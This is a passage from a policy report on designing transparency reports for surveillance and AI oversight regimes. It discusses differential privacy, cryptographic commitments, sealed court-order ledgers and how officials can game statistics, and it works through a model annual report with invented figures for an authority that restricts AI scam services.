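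When a regime delays publishing figures, readers learn about a bad practice only after it has gone on for years. It can reduce this problem by publishing national totals at once and the breakdown by company or region two years later. It should set the release date for each withheld figure in advance and report how many dates it postponed.

Grouping means merging categories so that no cell in a table contains only a few people. Suppose four districts issued 60, 25, 12 and 3 orders. If the regime leaves out the 3 but publishes the total of 100, anyone can work out the missing number by subtraction. It would have to merge the two smallest districts and publish 15, but readers could no longer compare those two. Bellon and colleagues had to exclude the reports of 17 companies because these gave only one total for all national security demands. A regime should choose its groups before it knows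 the numbers, or officials could hide a district's embarrassing figure by merging it with an unremarkable one.

Redacted decisions give readers the reasons for a ruling, which a table of figures cannot. ODNI describes a January 2025 opinion in which the surveillance court refused to let the FBI use a classified technique because the FBI had not shown probable cause to believe that a foreign power or its agent was using each of the places or facilities to be monitored. The government released the opinion 164 days later. In February 2025 the court rejected a plan to collect intelligence on drug trafficking because the agencies' rules did not spell out the stricter legal test for information about Americans, then approved an amended version in April. A table would list both cases as refusals, without showing that the first was due to weak evidence and the second to a gap in the rules.

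Published opinions also reveal the rules a court applies, which an exact count of orders would not. Manes (2018) argues in *Secret Law* that secret rules and legal interpretations have governed the most controversial US security programmes, from surveillance to targeted killing. Donohue (2021) describes in *The Evolution and Jurisprudence of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court* an "explosion" in the number of public opinions over the previous eight years. Since 2024 the government has had 180 days to review significant opinions for release, but it can still withhold them or redact facts that readers need. A regime should therefore publish the total number of significant decisions its reviewers made, along with the decisions it releases.

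### Adding statistical noise

Another way to protect individuals is to add a small random number to each count. Differential privacy is a mathematical standard for how much noise this takes. It requires that, for any result the regime might publish,

P(result if a person is included) ≤ e^ε × P(result if that person is left out)

and the same with the two cases swapped. The regime chooses ε (epsilon), and a smaller value gives more privacy. If ε is 0.5, no result can be more than about 1.65 times as likely in one case as in the other, so a reader learns little about whether any particular person is in the data.

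If each person adds at most one to a count, the usual method produces noise with an average size of 1/ε, and 95% of results fall within about 3/ε of the truth. For a true count of 49:

| ε | Average error | Published figure, 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 46 to 52 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 43 to 55 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 19 to 79 |

Even the noisiest of these figures would be far more informative than "between zero and 499". But when the true count is three, an error of six either way makes the published figure useless. Privacy also weakens with every table that includes the same person. To protect people across 20 tables as well as ε = 0.5 does in one, the regime would need 20 times as much noise in each table, or about 120 either way.

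Noise would not have solved the FBI's problem with Twitter. Adding or subtracting six hides whether one person was a target, but not whether a platform received 600 orders or none. Noise also makes mistakes harder to spot, because rows no longer add up exactly to their totals, and it could let an official pass off a false number as a noisy one. An independent inspector should therefore draw the random numbers and keep a record of them.

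### Inspectors with full access

A regime can also show everything to inspectors with security clearances and let them publish their conclusions. This protects nearly all the details, but readers have to trust the inspectors. ODNI cites a September 2025 report in which the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board found that the intelligence agencies had updated their policies to comply with an executive order on privacy. That finding is useful, but it covers only the agencies' written policies, which staff might not follow.

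Inspectors should publish how many files they requested, how many the agency refused to show them, how they chose the cases and where they disagreed. They should write "We examined 200 of 10,000 files and found breaches in four" rather than "the agency is broadly compliant", so that readers have something to question next year.

### Checking totals against a sealed register

An exact official figure can be wrong for years before anyone notices. For 2021, the Justice Department reported 31,825 requests made through national security letters, while ODNI reported 39,214, 23% more. Nobody had publicly remarked on the difference until Bellon and colleagues raised it with ODNI, which confirmed that the lower number was right. A 2019 figure was also wrong because someone had swapped two digits, writing 19,601 instead of 19,061. As with the mismatched records under the EU's Digital Services Act,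 outsiders could find these errors because the same count appeared in two places.

Sequence numbers offer a simple check when there is only one count. Suppose an agency numbers its requests from 1 each year and claims that it made 600. If request number 900 later becomes public, the claim is false. A few documents even allow an estimate. If *k* randomly chosen documents become public and the highest number on them is *m*, the total is roughly

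m + m/k − 1

With five documents and a highest number of 900, that gives 1,079.

Bellon and colleagues tried a looser version of this check, using the file numbers on published letters. The file numbers rose faster than the official count of letters, perhaps because the FBI numbered some letters it never sent. They also rose unusually fast in 2014–2015 and 2018–2019, without a matching rise in the official count. ODNI did not comment on this, and outsiders don't know exactly how the FBI assigns the numbers. An agency could also defeat the check by keeping a second series of numbers for its most sensitive requests.

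When an official files a request, the regime stores the text in a secret register and publishes a hash of it the same day. A hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from the text. Changing even a comma produces a completely different hash, so nobody can later rewrite the request unnoticed.

The computer adds a long random number to the text before calculating the fingerprint. Otherwise, a suspect could calculate the fingerprint of a guess, such as "wiretap on John Smith, 3 May", and see whether it was on the list. Cryptographers call the result a commitment, because it fixes the content without revealing it. If each fingerprint also covers the one before it, nobody can remove an entry from the middle without causing a mismatch in the next fingerprint.

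Inspectors could open the register and count the entries, but some commitments let anyone check a total without opening a single one. In a Pedersen commitment, the regime publishes

C = g^m × h^r

for each entry, where *m* is the hidden number, *r* is random, and *g* and *h* are fixed public numbers. The calculation uses remainders after division by a very large prime, so nobody can work backwards to *m*. Let *m* be 1 if an order targets an American and 0 if it doesn't. Multiplying two commitments gives

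C₁ × C₂ = g^(m₁ + m₂) × h^(r₁ + r₂)

which is a commitment to the sum. If the regime announces a total of 49 and the sum of all the random numbers, anyone can multiply the published commitments and see whether they match.

The regime must also prove that every *m* is 0 or 1, or an official could reduce the total by entering −10. It can do so with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement about hidden data is true and reveals nothing else. Readers could still see the number of entries, so the regime would have to add dummy entries of zero if it wanted to hide that number.

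### A public ledger for sealed court orders

Frankle and colleagues designed a system of this kind for court orders that make technology companies hand over users' data. Courts seal many of these orders and forbid the companies to tell the users. Judge Smith had proposed a public cover sheet for each order, with basic facts such as the type of data and the length of the seal. The cryptographic version works in five steps:

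1. A judge approves an order and posts a commitment to it on a public ledger that nobody can edit, along with the date when the seal expires.
2. The investigating agency sends the order to the company. It posts a commitment to its own request, with a zero-knowledge proof that the request matches the order. If pointing to that order would reveal too much, the agency can instead prove that the request matches one of, say, 1,000 recent orders.
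3. The company checks the judge's signature and the agency's commitment, hands over the data, and posts a commitment and proof of its own.
4. Every few months, the judges calculate national totals without showing one another their figures. Each judge splits a figure into twelve random-looking shares and sends one to each of twelve appeals courts. With three courts, a judge who issued seven orders might send 52, −81 and 36. The courts combine their shares to get the national total, but no court learns any judge's figure.
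5. When the seal expires, anyone can ask for the order and check it against the original commitment.

The system was fast enough for the roughly 900 federal judges. The appeals courts' part of the calculation took less than 20 seconds for 1,000 judges, while having 300 judges calculate a total directly with one another took nearly eight minutes. Answering questions such as how many courts issued more than ten orders for Google's data took much longer, with the larger tests running for tens of minutes. Each proof was 287 bytes long, took between a few seconds and a couple of minutes to create, and took at most about a third of a second to check. But the team simulated all the judges on one computer with random data, so the times don't reflect slow networks or the difficulty of getting hundreds of courts to use new software.

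The team built proofs that two hidden entries match, but didn't build proofs for more complicated legal rules. Readers must also trust the judges to supply honest figures for the totals, because step 4 doesn't prove that a total matches the ledger. A regime that trusted its reviewers less could add a check based on Pedersen commitments.

More fundamentally, the ledger cannot reveal a case that nobody entered. If an agency leaves out a request, the company can notice and tell the judge, and the agency can notice if the company leaves out its reply. But the two can collude and post nothing. Frankle and colleagues suggest that judges check the ledger when prosecutors use the data as evidence. That would not help with intelligence files that never reach a trial, or with unlogged searches like those the FBI ran for years.

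The system could still prevent some abuses. Frankle and colleagues mention a Brooklyn prosecutor arrested in 2016 for allegedly forging judges' signatures to eavesdrop on a love interest for about a year. No judge would have posted an entry for a forged order, so a company that required an entry would have refused to cooperate.

Later researchers have tried to make the entry unavoidable. *Automatic verification of transparency protocols (extended version)* (2023) analyses transparent decryption, in which automated trustees hold the keys to encrypted data and decrypt it only if the request is already in a log that the people concerned can inspect. An agency would then have to leave a trace to read the data, unless the trustees colluded or it got the data elsewhere.

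Web browsers such as Chrome already apply a similar rule. They generally reject a website's security certificate unless it comes with evidence that public logs include it. *SoK* (2023), a survey of log-based transparency tools, cites research that used these logs to reveal poor security practices. Courts have moved more slowly. In 2018 MIT News reported that Frankle's team was exploring a prototype with individual federal judges, but there is no public sign that any court has adopted the system.

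An AI oversight regime could adopt the browsers' rule without advanced cryptography. The law could require companies to ignore any official request to ban an account, hand over data or withdraw a model unless it had a register number. Officials would then have to register a request to have it carried out.

### How officials can game published figures

A register can prove that a total is correct, but not that it means much. Suppose police have a target of finding something in 40% of their searches, and currently do so in 20 of 100. They could meet the target by adding 34 searches of people who are openly smoking cannabis, which would give them 54 finds in 134 searches, or just over 40%, without cutting any of the 80 fruitless searches. A regime should avoid setting targets for the rates it publishes, and should show the numbers behind each rate and how serious the finds were.

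An agency that wanted a smaller total could get one even more easily by changing the unit it counts, without changing anything else it did. One national security letter can contain several requests, and since 2015 there have been 3.8 requests per target on average. The FBI may count one person as two if agents spell the name differently in two letters. When the surveillance court approves several Section 702 programmes in one order, ODNI counts one order, while the courts' office counts one for each programme. An agency that switches units should have to publish both the old and new counts for at least two years, as with changed rules for crash reports.

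Officials can also choose flattering words for accurate figures. ODNI's summary for 2025 describes the FBI's searches for Americans as having "increased slightly", although they rose by 34%, and a 1.5% fall in the search terms used by other agencies as a slight decrease. Similarly, the FBI offered to let Twitter publish a reassuring phrase but not the number that would let readers check it. A regime can limit this by deciding several years ahead which figures to headline and in what order, and by letting an independent body write the commentary.

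### Whether reports constrain anyone

Sceptics suspect that transparency reports are mostly for display. Officials choose the figures, publish them in a form that few people can use, and point to the report when anyone complains. Readers get numbers but no right to see a file or stop a measure, so the regime could gain public trust without giving up any power.

Bellon and colleagues argue that public statistics deter abuse only if the data is usable and somebody regularly checks it, and they found both assumptions doubtful. The 23% error is one example. They also cite an internal study by the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the US federal courts, which found the official wiretap reports inaccurate and incomplete. Many documents about national security letters are scanned images, which are hard to analyse, because officials fear that digital files could contain hidden information.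 Plain text files would avoid the same risk.

The history of banding also supports the sceptics, because a measure meant to increase transparency came to limit it as well. The government introduced the bands in early 2014 to relax a complete ban on publishing such numbers. By September the FBI was using them to object that Twitter's draft went beyond what other companies could report.

But reporting rules have changed some things. A 2006 law required the Justice Department's inspector general to audit national security letters. The audits found that the FBI tracked the letters poorly, and the FBI built a new database. In 2015 Congress made it easier to challenge the secrecy orders attached to the letters, and all but two of the letters that Bellon and colleagues collected became public afterward. Requests about Americans fell after 2010, eventually to about their 2003 level. It isn't clear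 that publication caused the fall, and requests about foreigners rose during part of that period.

The clearest improvements came when an inspector could open the files or a law gave someone a new right. Figures alone seem to have done much less. A regime that wants its report to constrain it should therefore decide in advance what each important figure will trigger. For example, it could promise to suspend any type of automated ban if a random audit finds that more than 5% of those bans were wrong. Each report would then list the limits the regime had exceeded and how it responded. The sceptics are probably right about a regime that exceeds its limits year after year and never changes a rule.

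## A model annual report, worked through with invented figures

EU law requires authorities that deal with terrorist content online to publish a yearly report with figures on removal orders issued, whether companies complied, decisions requiring companies to take specific measures, reviews and their outcomes, and penalties. A completed report can still contain very little. Coimisiún na Meán's *Terrorist Content Online Regulation Transparency Report* (2025) covers the Irish media regulator's activities in 2024 in about a page. The regulator had decided that Meta, TikTok and X were exposed to terrorist content, but none had yet reported what it was doing about it. Nobody had sought a review, and there were no penalties. The report doesn't count removal orders because the Irish police issue them.

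Suppose a country has an authority that works to stop impersonation scams that use AI. Police and consumer protection officials ask it to restrict an AI service, for example by suspending accounts or switching off voice cloning, and a panel rules on each request. In one year the panel receives 400 requests and issues 380 orders. This scale is realistic, since the European Commission (2024) knew of at least 349 removal orders for terrorist content from authorities in six EU countries by the end of 2023.

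### The common minimum

The table lists the figures that any oversight regime should publish, filled in for the invented authority.

| Line | Unit | Denominator | Step it informs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafted | Requests numbered on first contact | – | Necessity | 430 |
| Filed | Formal requests | Drafts | Necessity | 400 of 430 |
| Withdrawn | Requests dropped after filing | Requests filed | Necessity | 12 of 400 |
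| Granted as asked | Requests | Requests filed | Necessity | 340 of 400 |
| Narrowed | Requests granted with a smaller scope or shorter duration | Requests filed | Necessity | 40 of 400 |
| Refused | Requests | Requests filed | All four | 8 of 400 |
| Reach | Accounts restricted, targeted or not, and for how many days | Orders | Balance | Two versions below |
| Yield | Orders that achieved their recorded purpose | Orders | Suitability | Two versions below |
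| Time | Days from first contact to ruling | Requests ruled on | Suitability | Median 6, longest 70 |
| Notice | Orders where the people affected received reasons and appeal instructions | Orders | Balance | 342 of 380 |
| Appeals | Orders appealed, by outcome | Orders | Balance | 60 of 380: 15 reversed, 45 upheld |
| Audit of orders | Wrong orders in a random sample | Unappealed orders audited | Balance | 6 of 100 |
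| Audit of refusals | Wrong refusals | Refusals audited | Balance | 1 of 8 |
| Changed definitions | Changes, with last year's figure under both rules | – | Depends on the figure | 1 |

No line measures whether the aim is legitimate, because counting can hardly settle that.

The European Commission's template for platform reports, set out in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024), has some rules worth copying. If one order lists ten items and another lists one, the platform reports two orders and eleven items. It enters a zero if something could have happened but didn't, and leaves the cell blank if it could never have happened. A report that omits a section without a specific and objective reason is incomplete. A platform that corrects an old report must mark and explain the changes, and every version must stay public for five years. Such rules matter because many platforms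 do not clearly explain how they compile their statistics, according to *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025).

### How many orders were wrong

The panel granted 380 of 400 requests, an approval rate of 95%, but 40 of those were granted in narrowed form. The other 20 were withdrawn or refused, so 60 of the 400 requests (15%) were changed or stopped. Including the 30 drafts that officials never filed raises that share to 90 of 430, or 21%.

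None of these percentages shows how often the panel was wrong. Here, an order is wrong if the panel should have refused the request on the evidence it had. The appeals and the audit together give an estimate:

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible share, from appeals alone | 15 ÷ 380 | 3.9% |
| Highest possible share, from appeals alone | (15 + 320) ÷ 380 | 88% |
| Estimated wrong orders among the 320 unappealed | 6 ÷ 100 × 320 | about 19 |
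| Estimated wrong orders in total | 15 + 19 | about 34 (9%) |
| Low end of the range | 15 + 2.8% of 320 | about 24 (6%) |
| High end of the range | 15 + 12.5% of 320 | about 55 (14%) |

The 2.8% and 12.5% are the ends of the 95% confidence interval for six errors in 100 cases. The auditors read almost a third of the unappealed orders, so a finite population correction would narrow the range to about 25 to 51.

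A careless reader could draw three other error rates from the same report. The reversal rate of 25% (15 of 60) greatly overstates the problem. The audit's 6% leaves out orders that people successfully appealed. An authority that counted only orders reversed on appeal as errors would report 3.9%. Agarwal and colleagues warn that such a definition is circular, because appeals could never contradict it.

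The estimate of 34 depends on the appeal rulings. If five of the 45 unsuccessful appeals should have succeeded, the estimate would rise to 39, so the auditors should also re-decide a sample of those appeals. Some of the 15 reversals may have rested on new evidence, and if four of them did, the estimate would fall to 30.

The auditors re-decided all eight refusals, so this audit has no sampling error. One refusal was wrong, an error rate of 12.5%, compared with 9% for orders. The panel made about 34 wrongful grants and only one wrongful refusal, so the higher rate for refusals doesn't show that it is too strict.

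### The same error rate with different reach and yield

Whether a 9% error rate is acceptable depends on what the orders do. Suppose each order's recorded purpose is to halve, within 60 days, reports of scams that use the service. The authority might issue narrow orders, each against a few accounts, or broad orders that switch off a feature for thousands of people.

| | Narrow orders | Broad orders |
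|---|---|---|
| Accounts restricted per order | 5 | 20,000 |
| Accounts restricted in total | 1,900 | 7.6 million |
| Median days in force | 14 | 180 |
| Orders that achieved their purpose | 285 (75%) | 19 (5%) |
| Accounts restricted per successful order | 7 | 400,000 |
| Accounts restricted by the 34 wrong orders | 170 | 680,000 |

The narrow orders look proportionate. They wrongly suspend about 170 accounts for about two weeks, while scam reports fall by half after 285 orders. The broad orders wrongly remove a feature from 680,000 accounts for about six months, and 361 of the 380 fail to achieve their purpose. They would look disproportionate even if the panel had made no mistakes, because it would still have restricted 400,000 accounts for each success.

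The figure of 170 is based on the assumption that wrong orders are the same size as the rest. If one of the 34 had covered 1,000 accounts, that order alone would have affected more people than the other 33 together. Auditors should therefore publish the number of accounts covered by each wrong order they find.

The 75% yield may also overstate how well the narrow orders worked. Officials probably ask for an order when scam reports are at their peak, and many peaks pass without any intervention. The 20 requests that officials withdrew or the panel refused offer a rough comparison. If scam reports also halved in 12 of those 20 cases (60%), the orders might have added only 15 percentage points, and 20 cases are too few to rule out that the orders had no effect. The comparison is also imperfect because the panel presumably refused the weaker requests. The authority should still publish what happened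 in those cases, since doing so takes little work and gives readers something to compare the 75% with.

### Removing one line at a time

Leaving out the eight refusals would do no harm, because anyone could recover the number by subtracting the other outcomes from 400. But a regime that leaves out a category will often also change the total or merge the category with another. The next table assumes the authority does this with withdrawals and narrowed requests.

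| Line removed | What a reader learns with it | What a reader learns without it |
|---|---|---|
| Drafted | 21% of requests were changed or stopped | 15% were |
| Withdrawn | The panel approved 95% of requests | It approved 380 of 388, or 98% |
| Narrowed | 15% of filed requests were changed or stopped | 5% were |
| Reach | Wrong orders restricted 170 accounts, or 680,000 | There were 34 wrong orders of unknown size |
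| Yield | 285 orders achieved their purpose, or 19 did | The panel issued 380 orders |
| Time | Some requests waited up to 70 days | Orders may or may not have come too late |
| Notice | In 38 cases, the people affected were not properly told | Everyone had a fair chance to appeal, as far as readers know |
| Appeals | About 34 orders were wrong | About 23 were, if readers apply the audit's 6% to all 380 |
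| Audit of orders | Between 24 and 55 orders were probably wrong | Between 15 and 335 were |
| Audit of refusals | One refusal was wrong | Between none and eight were |
| Changed definitions | Requests fell by 2% | Requests fell by 20% |

The last row assumes that the authority used to count each extension of an order as a new request. Last year's total was 500 under the old rule and 410 under the new one.

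The authority has more reason to publish some figures than others. Leaving out withdrawals or merging narrowed requests with the rest makes the panel look more lenient than it was, so a panel accused of rubber-stamping has good reason to publish both figures. It has much less reason to publish an audit, which more than doubles the number of errors that readers know about. The law should be firmest about the audit, because an authority is least likely to volunteer it.

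### Which five lines matter most

If a regime can publish only five lines, it should choose these, in order of importance:

1. Reach, including how long each restriction lasted
2. Yield
3. Audits of orders and refusals
4. Decisions by outcome: granted as asked, narrowed, withdrawn and refused
5. Appeals by outcome

Reach comes first because it varies so much. The broad and narrow orders included the same number of wrong orders, but the broad ones wrongly restricted 4,000 times as many accounts. Without an audit, the number of wrong orders could be anywhere from 15 to 335, a factor of only 22. Yield comes next because a measure that achieves nothing is hard to justify however few people it affects. Reach and yield are enough to condemn the broad orders, even with no information about errors.

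An audit that finds six wrong orders in 100 means little to readers who don't know what the orders did, which is a reason to put the reach and yield figures first. There is still a good case for starting with the audit, because the authority compiles those figures itself and decides what counts as a success, while someone else does the audit. The auditors could meet much of this objection by also checking the reach and yield of the 100 orders they read.

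Decisions by outcome rank fourth because they are the only one of the five to give direct evidence of necessity. The 40 narrowed requests show that the panel sometimes found a milder measure. Appeals rank fifth because they partly duplicate the audit, but they also provide a check on it. If auditors had found no errors among 100 orders drawn from all 380, the 15 reversals would show that the true error rate was above zero. The regime can also publish reversals before every appeal has finished, since later rulings can only raise the count.

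If a regime restricts people secretly, its report should cover notice instead of appeals, because there would be few or no appeals to report. Changes in definition don't need their own line if the regime footnotes each affected figure. Drafts are easy to pad. Waiting times matter less than the length of the restriction, although a licensing regime might reasonably rank waiting times higher.

### Questions the table leaves open

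The figures don't show how many of the 340 requests the panel granted as asked could have been narrower. The auditors asked only whether the panel should have refused each one. If they also asked whether a shorter or smaller order would probably have worked, they could estimate how many orders went further than necessary. That estimate would be less certain than the error rate, because nobody tried the milder orders.

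The auditors may also miss the errors that matter most to people outside the authority. Agarwal and colleagues describe a 2019 study of the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which rules on former soldiers' benefit claims. The board randomly chose 5–10% of its draft decisions for a quality review, but the study found that the review had no appreciable effect on how often cases were later sent back. The invented authority could likewise track what happens to its audited orders on appeal. If appeal bodies reversed many orders that the auditors had approved, readers should trust the estimate of 34 less.

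The table also omits scams that no official asked the authority to stop. If the panel's reputation for strictness deterred officials from filing, the count of one wrongful refusal would greatly understate the harm from inaction. A survey of victims could show how many reported a scam that led to no request, but not how many of those scams would have justified an order.

### The five lines and published standards

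Three published standards call for some of the same figures. *The Santa Clara Principles*, revised in 2020 and 2021, and the DSA template cover companies that moderate content. *The Principles* (2014) cover government surveillance and are closer to the position of a public authority. More than 400 organisations had adopted an earlier version of them.

| Line | *The Santa Clara Principles* | DSA template | *The Principles* |
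|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | Items and accounts acted against | Measures taken, by type | Individuals affected |
| Yield | Not requested | Exposure to forbidden content | Not requested |
| Audits | Outside audits encouraged | Accuracy of automated moderation | Independent check of published figures |
| Decisions by outcome | State requests acted on or not | Orders and notices received, actions taken after notices | Requests approved and rejected |
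| Appeals by outcome | Successful and unsuccessful | Upheld, partly reversed, reversed or no decision | Not requested |

The standards mostly support the choice to report reach, decisions and appeals. None includes a count of the requests a reviewer narrowed, and none requires an independent random audit of decisions. A report would satisfy *The Principles* if it gave 380 approvals, eight rejections and the number of people affected, broken down by company, requesting authority, type and purpose. Its readers would know the approval rate and the reach but have no figures for errors or results.

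The DSA template comes closest to requiring platforms to report yield. They must report how much illegal or forbidden content people saw, for example as a share of all views. If that share fell after a platform introduced a new type of restriction, the restriction may have helped. But the figure covers the whole service, so it can't show which of several measures worked. Where applicable, platforms must also estimate how many views such content received before they acted.

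The comparison also suggests two additions to the common minimum. *The Santa Clara Principles* ask how many posts and accounts a company restored without an appeal after recognising its own mistake. If the invented authority had lifted four unappealed orders for that reason, at least 19 orders (5%) would have been wrong instead of 15. The auditors would then draw their sample from the other 316 unappealed orders.

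The other addition is a breakdown by who made the request, which *The Santa Clara Principles* and *The Principles* both call for. Suppose police filed 300 of the 400 requests and consumer protection officials filed 100, and all 20 that the panel refused or officials withdrew came from the consumer side. The approval rate would be 100% for the police and 80% for consumer officials. The police may have prepared better requests, but the panel may also have been reluctant to question them. To find out, auditors could sample each group's orders separately and compare what share were wrong.
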